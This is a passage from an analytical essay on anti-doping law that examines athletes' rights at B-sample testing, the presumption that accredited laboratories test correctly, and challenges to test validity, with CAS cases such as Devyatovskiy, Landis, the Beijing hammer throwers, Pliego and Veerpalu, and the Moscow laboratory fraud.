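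The laboratory split Devyatovskiy's B sample between two bottles. On the evening of 30 July he agreed that Sergey Beliaev would represent him at the splitting and at the analysis of the first bottle. The Belarusian federation's disciplinary commission later cleared Devyatovskiy, finding that he had no opportunity to attend or to send a representative of his choice. WADA appealed and asked for an eight-year ban.

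The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2015_A_3977 WADA vs Belarus Athletic Federation & Vadim Devyatovskiy* records that the panel was comfortably satisfied that Devyatovskiy had accepted Beliaev as his representative. But this late acceptance did not waive his right to a reasonable opportunity to attend or to send an expert of his choice. The panel derived that right from a general legal principle that a party may be present when evidence against it is collected, and held that the athlete must be able to exercise the right in practice. It dismissed WADA's appeal on 31 March 2016.

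WADA's alternative allegation of use, rather than presence, also failed. The panel accepted that analytical evidence too weak to prove presence can help to prove use, but only alongside other evidence. Speculation that the Belarusian federation had organised doping, and that Devyatovskiy had taken part, was not enough.

Since 2002, CAS had thus extended the protection from an athlete who had no notice at all to one who had agreed to a representative. The extensions are consistent if the aim is to give the athlete a real choice. They are harder to justify as a way of catching laboratory errors, because the panel decided Devyatovskiy's case on who chose the observer and did not need to find that the laboratory had made any mistake.

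The 2027 laboratory standard gives an athlete in Devyatovskiy's position a weaker right to attend testing than the panel did. Under WADA's rules for reanalysing stored samples, the athlete may watch the sample being split but has no right to watch the analysis of the first part, because it counts as the A sample. The panel had said that Devyatovskiy should have had a chance to attend the analysis of the first bottle, among other steps.

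### The Code's causation test

The 2009 edition of WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* had a general provision that a departure from the rules invalidated a result only if it had caused that result. CAS panels nevertheless discarded B results without asking about causation, because they considered the right to attend fundamental. The 2021 edition has a specific provision, Article 3.2.3(iii), for a failure to give the athlete the required notice of the B sample opening. It works in two steps.

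1. The athlete must show that the failure could reasonably have caused a violation based on an adverse analytical finding.
2. If the athlete succeeds, the organisation must prove that the failure did not cause the finding.

According to WADA's comment in the 2021 edition, an organisation could meet its burden by showing, for example, that an independent witness observed the opening and analysis of the B sample and saw no irregularities.

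The 2027 edition goes further, with a comment aimed at "fundamental", the word CAS had relied on. Under this comment in WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), even a breach that a panel calls "fundamental" cannot void a finding unless it could reasonably have caused that finding. The Code requires panels to use its comments when interpreting it. This one takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves little room for the reasoning that cleared Varis and Tong.

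A sensible reading of the causation test is that the panel must ask whether the B sample might have failed to confirm the A if the athlete had been there. If the test were taken literally, the article would protect nobody. A laboratory reports an adverse analytical finding from the A sample, usually weeks before anyone opens the B, so a missed invitation to the B opening could never cause that report.

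Even on that reading, much depends on how easily an athlete can show that the breach "could reasonably" have mattered. A lenient panel might accept that any opening of the B sample without an outside observer could have concealed a swapped or contaminated sample. The organisation would then have to prove that nothing of the kind happened. A stricter panel might demand evidence of a specific fault, which an excluded athlete would struggle to provide because there are no documents of the faults that only an observer could have noticed.

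The lenient reading fits WADA's 2021 example better. If athletes had to identify a specific fault first, an organisation would rarely need to call a witness just to say that nothing went wrong.

Tong's case could be decided either way under this test, depending on how strictly the test is read. On the lenient reading, the judo federation would have had to prove that the laboratory handled her B sample properly. On the strict reading, she would probably have lost, because her successful argument was that she had been excluded from the B sample analysis, and it did not depend on any identified laboratory fault.

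Varis's case would fit the article awkwardly, because the article covers notice and her complaint was about the date. A panel might instead apply the separate rule on laboratory errors, under which causation also matters and the burden of proof can shift. Under either rule, the biathlon union could not have relied on Jannier as an independent witness and would have needed other evidence that the test was sound.

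### Presence as a check on error

Both sides of this disagreement assume that the athlete's presence has some value, but they differ over why. The reason determines what should happen when an organisation fails to respect the athlete's right to be present. One justification is that the athlete serves as an extra safeguard against false results.

1. Laboratories sometimes make mistakes when they open or test a B sample.
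2. Some of those mistakes are visible to a person in the room but leave no trace in the records.
3. The athlete or the athlete's expert is more likely to notice them than laboratory staff are, or at least more willing to report them.
4. A B result obtained without such an observer is therefore less reliable than one obtained with an observer.

De Boer's testimony supports the second premise. The third premise is plausible if an expert attends, but less so if the athlete attends alone, since the athlete may know nothing about mass spectrometry. If the director refuses permission to watch the later steps, even an expert sees little beyond the handling of the bottle.

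If all four premises hold, they justify giving an unobserved result less weight but not disregarding it, and the reduction may be small. With the invented error rates from the earlier example and ten times the numbers, a laboratory reports 6,500 positive A samples: 6,300 from doped athletes, 100 from clean athletes with a misleading biological trait, and 100 from clean athletes because of a mix-up. If one mix-up in ten recurs in the B test and there are no observers, 110 of the 6,410 confirmed findings are false, or about 1.72 per cent. If observers catch half of the repeated mix-ups, 105 of 6,405 are false, or about 1.64 per cent.

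Sparing five athletes out of 6,500 is worthwhile if attendance costs little. But it would be strange to discard every unobserved result for an improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and observers do not help the 100 athletes with the trait.

The calculation leaves out fraud. A laboratory would find it much harder to swap a bottle in front of the athlete's expert, and may not try if it expects one to attend. An observer could be worth far more than calculated here when there is good reason to suspect the laboratory or the accuser.

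On this justification, an independent witness is a fair substitute for the athlete if the witness is competent and sees as much as the athlete would. A continuous recording might do nearly as well. The Code's causation test also follows from this justification, because an observer's absence doesn't matter if other evidence rules out an error.

### Presence as something owed to the accused

The other justification is based on the athlete's position. Because of strict liability, the laboratory's result can decide almost the whole case, and the accuser arranges the test. An athlete who could lose several years of a career on that evidence should be able to watch it being gathered, just as a party to a lawsuit may attend the inspection of a disputed building. CAS made this argument when it objected to treating an athlete as an object, and again when it invoked the right to be present at the collection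 of evidence.

A second premise is that once a laboratory has broken the seal, no later hearing can restore the athlete's chance to inspect it intact. An apology or a retest gives the athlete something, but not the inspection the rules entitled them to.

These two premises show that officials wrong an athlete when they shut them out of the B sample test, even if the result is correct. They do not show that a panel must discard the result. The panel could instead order the federation to pay costs or compensation, or shorten the ban. The argument for discarding the result also needs the premise that no milder remedy would make organisations respect the right.

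That premise has some merit. If accurate results always stand, an organisation that feels sure of the athlete's guilt can skip the invitation without weakening its case, and nearly every organisation that brings a charge feels sure. WADA can act against organisations that break its standards, which gives them some reason to comply, but the athlete gains nothing from that action.

The objection to the strict remedy is that it harms other people. If Tong did take clenbuterol deliberately, her opponent in the final lost a gold medal because an administrator failed to send a letter. Her opponent had done nothing wrong and had no say in the matter.

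### When the result is plainly right

The two justifications lead to different conclusions when officials exclude an athlete whose guilt is hardly in doubt. Suppose a rower tests positive for a steroid. Her federation sends notice of the B test to an address it knows is out of date, and the laboratory opens the bottle without her. A retired judge with no ties to either side watches from the seal check to the final reading, and a camera records everything. The B sample contains the same steroid. DNA shows that the urine in both bottles is hers, and police later find messages in which she ordered the drug and discussed when to take it.

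If the purpose of her presence is to catch mistakes, it was not needed here. The judge, the recording and the DNA test rule out nearly every mistake she could have seen, and her own messages explain the result. Under the 2027 comment, the finding should stand.

If the federation owed her the chance to attend, it knowingly wronged her. Under the reasoning in *Tong*, a panel would discard the B result, and the charge of presence would fail. She might still lose the case, because the federation could charge her with use, relying on the messages and any analytical evidence the panel still admitted. Devyatovskiy escaped that charge because WADA had only speculation to add to the laboratory results.

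So the strict remedy often does less harm than it appears to. When messages or a confession leave no serious doubt about guilt, they can usually support a charge that does not depend on the B test. When the laboratory's work is the only evidence, the result is seldom so clearly correct, and the absence of an observer is a stronger reason to doubt it.

The case is harder if there are no messages but the judge, the recording and the DNA test remain. The B result is still very reliable, but discarding it would probably clear a doped athlete, because a charge of use would have little independent evidence behind it. The choice is then between punishing the federation in a way that is unfair to her competitors and telling the athlete that the breach has no consequence for her case.

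The federation's conduct seems relevant to that choice. If a clerk mistyped her address, annulling the whole case would be out of proportion, and an award of costs or a modest reduction in the ban would be fairer. If the federation deliberately kept her away, the argument for discarding the result is much stronger, because an accuser should not benefit from breaking a rule on purpose. Under the older CAS awards, a B result was thrown out whether the breach was careless or deliberate, and the 2027 comment does not distinguish between the two either. An AI developer deliberately shut out of a retest could face the same problem, because a rule concerned only with accuracy would offer no remedy if the result was still correct.

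## Accredited laboratories and the presumption that they tested correctly

An observer at a B test sees only a small part of one laboratory's work. For the rest, hearing panels presume that a WADA-accredited laboratory followed the rules, and an athlete who disagrees has to prove that it didn't. According to German Sport University Cologne's *Doping Control*, 30 laboratories worldwide held this accreditation on 10 February 2026.

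### Earning accreditation

Under the 2027 laboratory standard, a laboratory may spend up to three years as a candidate and up to three more on probation before WADA accredits it. WADA can extend either period in exceptional circumstances.

To become a candidate, a laboratory mainly has to show that it has backing. Its host, often a university or hospital, must guarantee at least three years of funding. Anti-doping organisations must promise it at least 3,000 samples a year, including 2,500 of urine. Its country must have a sound national testing programme, have ratified the UNESCO convention and have paid its annual contribution to WADA. Even then, WADA's Executive Committee may reject the laboratory because the region does not need another one.

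The candidate then finds an accredited laboratory to train it and starts analysing blind samples, which WADA supplies without saying what they contain.

| Stage | Blind samples | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | At least 10 | Agreement with a mentor laboratory; assessment visit by WADA |
| Probation | At least 15, over about a year | ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation; two research projects; liability insurance of at least $2 million a year |
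| Final test | At least 15, with results normally due within seven days | Second assessment visit by WADA |

ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds. An accreditation body separate from WADA checks the laboratory against this standard and lists the methods the laboratory is competent to run, known as its scope. In Britain, for example, UKAS (2025) publishes the scope of the Drug Control Centre at King's College London.

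For its first year, a newly accredited laboratory must get a second opinion from another accredited laboratory before it reports any adverse analytical finding (a positive result).

### Keeping it

WADA accredits laboratories for one year at a time. Its certificate for the Seibersdorf laboratory in Austria, *Accredited Laboratory*, runs from 1 January to 31 December 2026. To stay accredited, a laboratory must normally analyse at least 3,000 samples a year, publish research at least every two years and admit assessors, who occasionally come unannounced. It must also be independent, so no anti-doping organisation, sports body or government department concerned with sporting performance may run it, and it must control its own budget and staff.

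WADA keeps sending accredited laboratories blind samples to check their work. AIMS, an alliance of sports federations, reports that each laboratory should analyse at least 20 proficiency samples a year. Some are double-blind, meaning that they look like ordinary athletes' samples, so the staff do not know that WADA is checking them.

WADA has three main sanctions for a laboratory that falls short. It can restrict the laboratory, which stops it using a particular method or testing for a particular class of drugs. It can suspend the laboratory's whole accreditation, or revoke it, in which case the laboratory has to seek accreditation again. The laboratory can appeal against suspension or revocation. In 2016, SBS's *Athletes can trust drug tests despite lab bans* reported that WADA had recently suspended laboratories in Beijing, Lisbon and Bloemfontein and revoked the accreditation of one in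 Russia. WADA's president at the time, Craig Reedie, conceded that some athletes might understandably doubt the system, and told them that their samples would now go to one of the 31 remaining laboratories.

Passing the blind tests is limited evidence of a laboratory's accuracy. Suppose a new laboratory gets all 40 of its pre-accreditation samples right. If it makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of samples, independently each time, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − *e*)^40. This falls below the conventional statistical threshold of 5 per cent only when *e* is above about 7 per cent. By that standard, a perfect score rules out an error rate of one in ten but not one in twenty.

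A laboratory would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row to rule out an error rate of one in 10,000, the rate of random mix-ups in the earlier invented example. At 20 samples a year each, all 30 laboratories together would take fifty years to produce that many. Anyone accrediting AI evaluators would have the same problem. Blind samples are much better at finding a method that does not work, or a laboratory that cannot run it, because those faults cause frequent mistakes.

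### Article 3.2.2, step by step

Under Article 3.2.2 of the Code, accredited laboratories are presumed to have tested correctly. New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission reproduces the 2027 edition, with WADA's comment on the standard of proof at each step.

1. The panel presumes that the accredited laboratory analysed and looked after the sample in accordance with the laboratory standard.
2. The athlete must prove, on the balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from that standard.
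3. The athlete must also show that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the adverse analytical finding. WADA describes this as a somewhat lower standard than the balance of probability.
4. If the athlete succeeds, the organisation must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the finding.

Suppose a laboratory's records do not show who had a rower's test tube for an hour. She can prove the gap from the laboratory's papers. If another athlete's tube, containing the same steroid, was on the same bench during that hour, a panel might well accept that staff could have confused the two. The organisation would then have to prove that they did not, perhaps with the B test, which used a separate bottle on a different day. But if the laboratory had only left a date off a form, she would fail at the third step, and the organisation would not have to disprove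 anything.

The second step is hard without documents, and WADA limits which ones the athlete can see. Under the 2027 laboratory standard, WADA treats a method as fit for purpose once it is within a laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 scope. The laboratory then does not have to give any third party its validation studies (the experiments that showed the method worked) or its results on the blind samples. The article makes no exception for a hearing panel. A laboratory that uses a method outside its scope loses this protection and may have to produce both.

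### Floyd Landis

The American cyclist Floyd Landis finished first in the 2006 Tour de France. He gave a urine sample after stage 17, on 20 July, and the accredited laboratory at Châtenay-Malabry, near Paris, reported synthetic testosterone. The B test gave the same result. Landis's lawyers attended it with Douwe de Boer, the scientist who also gave evidence for Varis.

The laboratory had used two methods. The first measures the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related natural steroid, and a ratio of four or more is considered suspicious. The second, the carbon isotope test, compares the breakdown products of testosterone with a steroid that doping does not affect. A difference of three units or more points to a synthetic source.

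In September 2007 an American arbitration panel dismissed the charge based on the steroid ratio, because the laboratory's work had not met the standard. A majority upheld the charge based on the isotope test, and the panel disqualified Landis from the Tour and banned him for two years. The dissenting arbitrator saw a "plethora of laboratory errors" and no reliable evidence of doping.

On appeal, Landis tried to remove the presumption by attacking the laboratory accreditation it rests on. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008) sets out his three main arguments.

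- The accreditation documents did not name the particular procedure that the laboratory had used for one part of the isotope test. The panel replied that the French accreditation body had reviewed and approved the test as a whole, including its parts.
- The documents gave the test's margin of uncertainty as 20 per cent, while the laboratory claimed 0.8 units. The panel accepted that the 20 per cent was a mistake, which the accreditation body had corrected in December 2006. It added that the result would have been positive with either margin.
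- One technician had not finished her training when the auditor visited. The panel found her competent to do the tasks that the laboratory gave her.

The result helped the prosecution because it was too far over the limit for a small measurement error to explain. For one breakdown product, the gap was 6.14 units in the A sample and 6.39 in the B sample, against a limit of 3.8 after allowing for uncertainty.

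Several of Landis's experts also criticised the laboratory for practices that the standard did not forbid. The panel refused to hold the laboratory to a stricter standard than the written one. This makes the rules predictable for laboratories, but it means an athlete can show that a laboratory did poor work and still not prove a departure from the standard.

*CAS 2007_A_1394 Floyd Landis vs USADA*, an entry in Doping.nl's online database of doping decisions, records that Landis had not rebutted the presumption and that the two-year ban stood. ANADO, an association of national anti-doping organisations, advised in a legal note that laboratory errors or bad practice will not necessarily rebut the presumption. In 2010 Landis admitted to years of doping, though he still denied using testosterone in that race.

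### Two hammer throwers in Beijing

Vadim Devyatovskiy, who later won the case about his choice of representative, came second in the hammer at the Beijing Olympics on 17 August 2008, and his fellow Belarusian Ivan Tsikhan came third. The accredited Beijing laboratory reported steroid ratios of 8.1 and 7.8 in their A samples, about twice the limit, and isotope results that pointed to synthetic testosterone. The B test results, obtained with the athletes' representatives present, matched these findings. The International Olympic Committee disqualified both men in December 2008 and took back their medals.

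WADA's science director told the appeal panel that the laboratory had analysed six blind samples by the isotope method since 2006, all satisfactorily, and that WADA had never suspended it. But the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2009/A/1752 Vadim Devyatovskiy v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)* (2010) found four departures in the laboratory's work on these two athletes' samples.

| Departure | Did the IOC overcome it? |
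|---|---|
| Some isotope values differed too much between the A and B samples | Yes for Tsikhan, no for Devyatovskiy |
| The laboratory did not properly document its quality controls, including one that failed | Yes |
| Staff interrupted an isotope run to move vials by hand, did not record this and supplied a reconstructed record | No |
| An analyst who had worked on the A samples also handled the open B samples | No |

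The third departure came to light because the athletes' experts compared two sets of papers. When the isotope instrument starts a run, it creates a file listing every vial and its position. The entries in that file should match the result sheet for each vial, and in March 2009 the experts pointed out that they did not. In July the IOC disclosed that staff had pasted the file together from several interrupted runs. At least one other athlete's vials had been in the same run. The laboratory never supplied the original files or adequately explained why it had replaced them.

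The laboratory also refused to hand over the general part of its operating procedures, about 253 pages, citing confidentiality. At one stage it offered to show the requested excerpts only to the three arbitrators, although the athletes were willing to sign a confidentiality agreement. The panel accepted that laboratories need some discretion, but held that the athletes should not suffer for lacking a specific document critical to their defence that only the laboratory controlled.

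The fourth departure broke a rule that WADA abolished at the start of 2009. The panel still applied the rule because it was in force when the laboratory did the tests. The panel followed an American case about the sprinter LaTasha Jenkins, in which arbitrators set aside positive results from two accredited laboratories because of a breach of the laboratory standard (Doping.nl, *AAA 2007 No. 30 190 00199 07 USADA vs Latasha Jenkins*).

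The panel also had to decide which burden of proof applied. Under the 2003 Code, an athlete who proved any departure shifted the burden to the organisation. The 2009 edition also required the athlete to show that the departure could reasonably have caused the finding, and the IOC had put this wording into its Beijing rules before that edition took effect. Because the IOC had written those rules, the panel resolved the conflict against it and used the 2003 test, which was easier for athletes to meet.

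For the last two departures, though, the panel did not ask in any detail whether they had caused the positive results. It called the rules on records and analysts mandatory safeguards and held that breaching either justified annulling the tests. It reasoned that athletes who face strict liability are entitled to strict compliance from the laboratory. On 10 June 2010 it ordered the IOC to return the medals, but said this did not exonerate the athletes. By then, according to Fox Sports' *CAS reinstates Olympic medals for hammer throwers*, the silver had gone to Krisztián Pars of Hungary and the bronze to Koji Murofushi of Japan.

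Tsikhan would probably lose under the 2027 rules. The panel found no sign that anyone had mixed up his vials, and it was satisfied that his isotope result showed synthetic testosterone. It annulled the result because the laboratory had broken important rules, but WADA's new comment on "fundamental" breaches rejects that argument. The breach of the analyst rule would not help him either, because under the 2027 laboratory standard an athlete cannot rely on a requirement that WADA has dropped by the time of the hearing.

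Devyatovskiy would have a better chance. Wilhelm Schänzer, an expert witness for the IOC, called Devyatovskiy's isotope result borderline and said he would have checked the athlete's earlier tests before reporting it. With a result that close, unexplained shifts in the measurements could reasonably have caused the positive finding.

In 2012 the IOC used newer methods to reanalyse urine that Tsikhan had given at the 2004 Athens Games. Both samples contained the steroid metandienone, according to Doping.nl. That result shows why a panel that annuls a test may be reluctant to call the athlete innocent, though it doesn't settle whether he took testosterone before Beijing.

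### Paola Pliego

The Mexican fencer Paola Pliego lost her place at the 2016 Rio Olympics after the accredited laboratory in Mexico City reported modafinil, a stimulant, in her urine. After the Games, the accredited laboratory in Cologne analysed her urine and found no modafinil.

Her case is hard to fit into Article 3.2.2, because a contrary result from Cologne shows that something went wrong in Mexico City but not what. An athlete in her position might be unable to name the departure that the second step requires. She would do better to argue that the organisation had not proved the drug was present. The presumption covers how the laboratory worked and does not oblige a panel to believe its result when strong evidence contradicts it.

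Pliego was also lucky that a different laboratory became involved, since a second test in Mexico City might have repeated the mistake. Other athletes may struggle to get WADA's approval to change laboratories if no one yet suspects the first one of an error.

### Sochi and Moscow

WADA had also accredited the Moscow laboratory, whose director, Grigory Rodchenkov, ran the testing laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. In May 2016, after moving to the United States, Rodchenkov told the *New York Times* how staff there had protected Russian athletes who doped. At night they passed sealed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall to officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, who had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. Staff replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier, and added salt or water to match the density recorded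 on the collection form.

WADA commissioned the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate. His team found scratches inside bottle caps, more salt in some samples than human urine can contain, and male DNA in two samples from women ice hockey players. It also reported that the Moscow laboratory had told the sports ministry about suspicious results, and that the ministry had decided which athletes to protect.

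Blind samples are poorly suited to catching this kind of fraud. Rodchenkov's staff needed to be good chemists to carry it out, and a laboratory can analyse every proficiency sample correctly and still falsify the results of athletes whose code numbers somebody has passed to it.

Their fraud hid positive results, so its direct victims were the athletes who lost to doped Russians. It also made later charges hard to prove. Because the laboratory had reported the samples as negative, the IOC had no adverse analytical findings to rely on and had to prove each athlete's part in the scheme with other evidence. In February 2018 CAS found that evidence insufficient for 28 of the 39 Russian athletes whose appeals it decided, and upheld violations against the other 11.

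In 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's internal database. WADA made access to the original data a condition of readmitting Russia's anti-doping agency, and its experts copied the data in Moscow in January 2019. Investigators compared the two versions and found that hundreds of suspicious results were missing from the Moscow data. Someone had deleted some of them only weeks or days before the handover, and had planted messages suggesting that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. In December 2020 CAS held that Russia's agency had failed to hand over authentic data, and imposed two years of sanctions, half of what WADA had sought.

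WADA could detect the changes because it already held a copy that nobody in Moscow could alter. The planted messages show that the ability to alter records could also hurt an accused person. Someone who can erase a positive result from a laboratory's records can usually add one, and an athlete trying to prove a departure would have to rely on those same records.

### Is the presumption fair to the accused?

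One argument for the presumption is that it saves panels a lot of work. Landis's first hearing lasted nine days. If even a tenth of the 1,560 adverse findings in WADA's 2021 figures took as long, those hearings would take about 1,400 days. Arbitrators are also badly placed to audit a laboratory from scratch. The hammer throwers' panel stressed that none of its three members was a scientist, and it needed an independent expert to understand the isotope results.

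It is also somewhat fair to trust a laboratory that outsiders have inspected and tested for years. The athlete receives the main documents and can ask for a test of the B sample. An athlete who finds a departure from the testing rules only has to show that it could reasonably have affected the result, and the organisation then has to meet a much higher standard of proof.

However, the accused has to find the mistake, despite having the least information. The same panel warned that presumptions can produce false and unfair results unless the accused has a real way to rebut them. Two Olympic medallists with lawyers and several experts needed months to learn that a key record was a reconstruction, which a 19-year-old with little money would probably never have noticed.

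Suitable experts are also hard for athletes to find, since many of the people who know these methods best work in accredited laboratories. Landis's lawyers argued that WADA's ethical code prevented laboratory directors from testifying for athletes. Christiane Ayotte, then head of the Montreal laboratory, gave evidence against him. She acknowledged that she had never testified directly for an athlete challenging a result, but said that she had sometimes advised against pursuing a case. The panel found her objective. Even if every director is objective, athletes may have few expert witnesses to choose from.

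The rule that keeps proficiency results from the accused is the hardest part to defend. WADA's reason for it is that WADA already monitors the results itself. This reassures only someone who trusts WADA, and the athlete is often fighting WADA or an organisation it supports. If a laboratory had recently reported a drug in a blind sample that contained none, an athlete accused of taking that drug would have good reason to want to know. But laboratories reasonably worry that lawyers would search years of results for irrelevant mistakes.

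A narrower rule could address most of that worry. The laboratory would give its validation study and recent blind test results for the disputed method, in confidence, to a scientist appointed by the panel. It would keep the benefit of the presumption unless it refused. Such a rule might have helped Pliego if the Mexico City laboratory had made similar mistakes before. It would offer little protection if a laboratory, or a government behind it, was willing to falsify the results it handed over.

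## Challenges to the reliability of the test itself

Athletes who dispute a positive result can argue, as Landis did, that the laboratory ran a sound test badly. They can also argue that the test itself is unsound, because it reacts to something besides doping or because its decision limit is so low that some clean athletes exceed it.

Testing the B sample may expose bad laboratory work, but it cannot resolve the second complaint, because the same method would repeat the same mistake, as with the misleading trait in the earlier example.

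### What panels presume about tests and limits

Under Article 3.2.1 of the 2027 Code, which New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission reproduces in its own rules, panels presume that a method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientists or if it has been peer reviewed. An athlete can argue that neither condition was met, or try to show, on the balance of probability, that the method or limit is invalid anyway.

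Before doing either, the athlete must notify WADA and explain the basis of the challenge. Within ten days of receiving that notice and the case file, WADA may join the case as a party, make submissions without joining, or supply evidence. At CAS, the panel must appoint a scientific expert to assist it if WADA asks for one, but the article does not give the athlete the same right.

Bringing WADA in makes sense because a national federation rarely holds the data behind a test. But an athlete in a dispute with a federation may then end up facing the organisation that approved the test.

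The rules also exclude some evidence that athletes might offer in response. WADA's laboratory standard has long barred athletes from using a negative hair test to counter a positive urine test. A drug can show up in urine without leaving a detectable trace in hair, so the two results need not conflict. Lie-detector results do not count as reliable scientific evidence under a comment on Article 3.2 of the 2027 Code.

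An athlete also cannot challenge a minimum reporting level, the concentration below which WADA tells laboratories not to report certain drugs. The laboratory only estimates the concentration, but showing that the true figure may have been slightly under the level is not a defence. Athletes can still challenge decision limits.

### How the growth hormone test works

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, successfully challenged the reliability of a test for growth hormone. The body releases this hormone naturally in about ten pulses a day. The amount in the blood can be 500 times higher during a pulse than between pulses, so a high reading does not by itself prove doping. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* describes how the test deals with this problem.

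1. Natural growth hormone is a mixture of several forms in fairly stable proportions. The manufactured hormone contains only one of them, the 22-kilodalton form (a measure of its molecular weight).
2. An injection therefore increases that form's share of the total. It also makes the body release less of its own hormone, as *Detection of the GH Analogue Redalsomatropin Alfa in Sports Drug Testing* explains.
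3. Laboratory staff use antibodies to measure the 22-kilodalton form and, separately, a range of natural forms. They divide the first figure by the second.
4. They repeat the work with another kit, which uses different antibodies and has its own decision limit.

When the laboratory has tested both the A and B samples, a violation is proven only if the ratio exceeds the limit with both kits in each sample, so a single result under the limit clears the athlete.

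A WADA official took Veerpalu's blood in Estonia on 29 January 2011. The Cologne laboratory reported ratios of 2.62 for kit 1 and 3.07 for kit 2 in the A sample, then 2.73 and 2.00 in the B sample, all above the limits of 1.81 for kit 1 and 1.68 for kit 2. Veerpalu's expert watched the B test and saw nothing irregular. The federation's panel banned him for three years, saying it was in no position to review a method WADA had approved.

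### Why the panel accepted the test

CAS reviewed the method. Under the ski federation's 2011 rules, panels presumed that laboratories had done their work properly, but not that the tests were valid. The federation therefore had to prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the test was reliable.

Veerpalu argued that the ratio varied too much to be useful, because hard training, altitude or slow transport of the sample to the laboratory might change it. The panel accepted that exercise might raise the ratio somewhat, but not by enough to undermine the test. He also argued that the antibodies picked up other proteins. On this point, the panel relied on testimony from one of the test's developers and a peer-reviewed paper about the method.

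WADA had refused to give his experts the kits because it feared that doctors would use them to work out how to beat the test. The panel accepted this refusal too, because WADA had published the essentials of the method and had independent experts check it.

The panel was less convincing about financial conflicts of interest. The scientists who developed the test also made the kits and testified for the federation. The panel thought it highly unlikely that they would risk their reputations by hiding a fault, but they could have been honest and still overrated their own test.

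### Why it rejected the limits

WADA wanted limits that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed. It could not test enough people to observe such rare results directly, so its scientists measured a smaller group, fitted a curve to the ratios and used the curve to estimate the one-in-10,000 point.

The first study used 300 samples from the 2009 world athletics championships and the German anti-doping agency. Many contained too little hormone to be used. Athletes of African origin tended to have higher ratios than white athletes, so the scientists could not combine the two groups. They calculated limits for each group and applied the higher ones to everyone, which favoured the accused. But this meant the published limits were based on 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

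A group of 48 has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of including anyone beyond the true one-in-10,000 point, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose clean athletes' ratios follow a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell shape. With an invented median of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logarithm, the one-in-10,000 point is 0.8 × *e*^(3.72 × 0.2), or about 1.68. Researchers who measured 48 people would usually get an estimate somewhere between 1.43 and 1.97. With 1,000 people the range would narrow to about 1.62 to 1.74, provided they had chosen the right curve. (A limit on how often an AI model may misbehave would raise the same difficulty if the behaviour was rare.)

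WADA checked its limits against two later sets of samples. The first check included 711 new male samples for kit 1 but only 38 for kit 2. Even with the earlier data, WADA had just 142 male samples for kit 2 when it published the limits in June 2010. The second check, which finished after Veerpalu's test, had 352.

The panel gave three reasons for doubting the limits.

- **Missing samples.** The federation had not adequately explained which samples the scientists left out as suspicious, or why. Removing high values lowers the limit, so a mistaken exclusion would put clean athletes at risk.
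- **Small numbers.** The panel was not satisfied that the samples, especially for kit 2, were numerous enough to locate the one-in-10,000 point.
- **A change of curve.** The first study used a lognormal curve and the two checks used a different one, the gamma curve.

The lognormal curve fitted the later data badly, which was a good reason to change it. But the federation's witnesses had told the panel that WADA used lognormal curves, and the federation did not disclose the change until six months after the hearing. The panel believed that a lognormal curve would have produced significantly higher limits in the later studies.

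In March 2013 the panel overturned the ban because it could not rule out that Veerpalu's B sample would have been negative on kit 2 with a properly established limit. The panel did not find that the limits were wrong, and it noted that many factors suggested he had taken growth hormone. WADA had published and tested its method in the usual scientific way, but only WADA and the federation knew exactly how the scientists had calculated the limits.

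Veerpalu would probably lose under the 2027 Code. If WADA had consulted the relevant scientists before approving the limits, a panel would presume the limits were valid even without peer review. He would then have to show that they were more likely invalid than not, but the 2013 panel found only that the federation had failed to prove its case.

### A larger study and Patrick Sinkewitz

WADA commissioned a new study straight after the award. James Hanley and colleagues at McGill University in Montreal analysed 21,943 measurements from 30 accredited laboratories. They left out readings from athletes who had a medical exemption, had admitted using the hormone or had accepted their positive result, but kept other highly suspicious readings. *hGH isoform differential immunoassays applied to blood samples from athletes* (Hanley, Saarela and colleagues, 2014) reports the work. According to WADA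 (2014), two independent teams of statisticians had analysed the data behind its revised limits.

The limit for kit 1 stayed at 1.81, but the limit for kit 2 rose from 1.68 to 1.87. According to the German anti-doping agency, the most cautious estimates for kit 2 ranged from 1.67 to 1.77, and the new limit added a margin for statistical uncertainty.

So the panel was right to doubt the kit 2 limit. The new limit would not have cleared Veerpalu, whose lowest ratio on that kit was 2.00, but it would have cleared an athlete with a ratio of 1.75. The limit improved because the accuser had to justify it and failed. If the panel had presumed from the start that the limit was valid, WADA would have had less reason to commission the study.

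The German cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz gave his sample a month after Veerpalu, on the day of a race in Lugano. A German arbitrator acquitted him in June 2012 because nobody had adequately documented the limits. The national agency appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which decided the case in *CAS 2012/A/2857 Nationale Anti-Doping Agentur Deutschland v. Patrick Sinkewitz*.

| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
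|---|---|---|
| Limit in 2011 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Limit from January 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Veerpalu, A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu, B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz, A sample | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Sinkewitz, B sample | 3.16 | 2.34 |

This panel avoided the question that had decided Veerpalu's case. WADA had put the limits in guidelines, which were recommendations to laboratories rather than binding rules. The panel concluded that the limits guided laboratories' reporting but did not define doping. It could therefore disregard them and ask experts what Sinkewitz's ratios meant.

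Six experts for the agency testified that the ratios were clearly abnormal and showed that he had taken the hormone. His own experts replied that there was too little data to exclude a false positive, and one of them would say only that doping was "likely". The panel believed the agency's experts. It also relied on the McGill study, in which nearly all the men's ratios were below 1.5.

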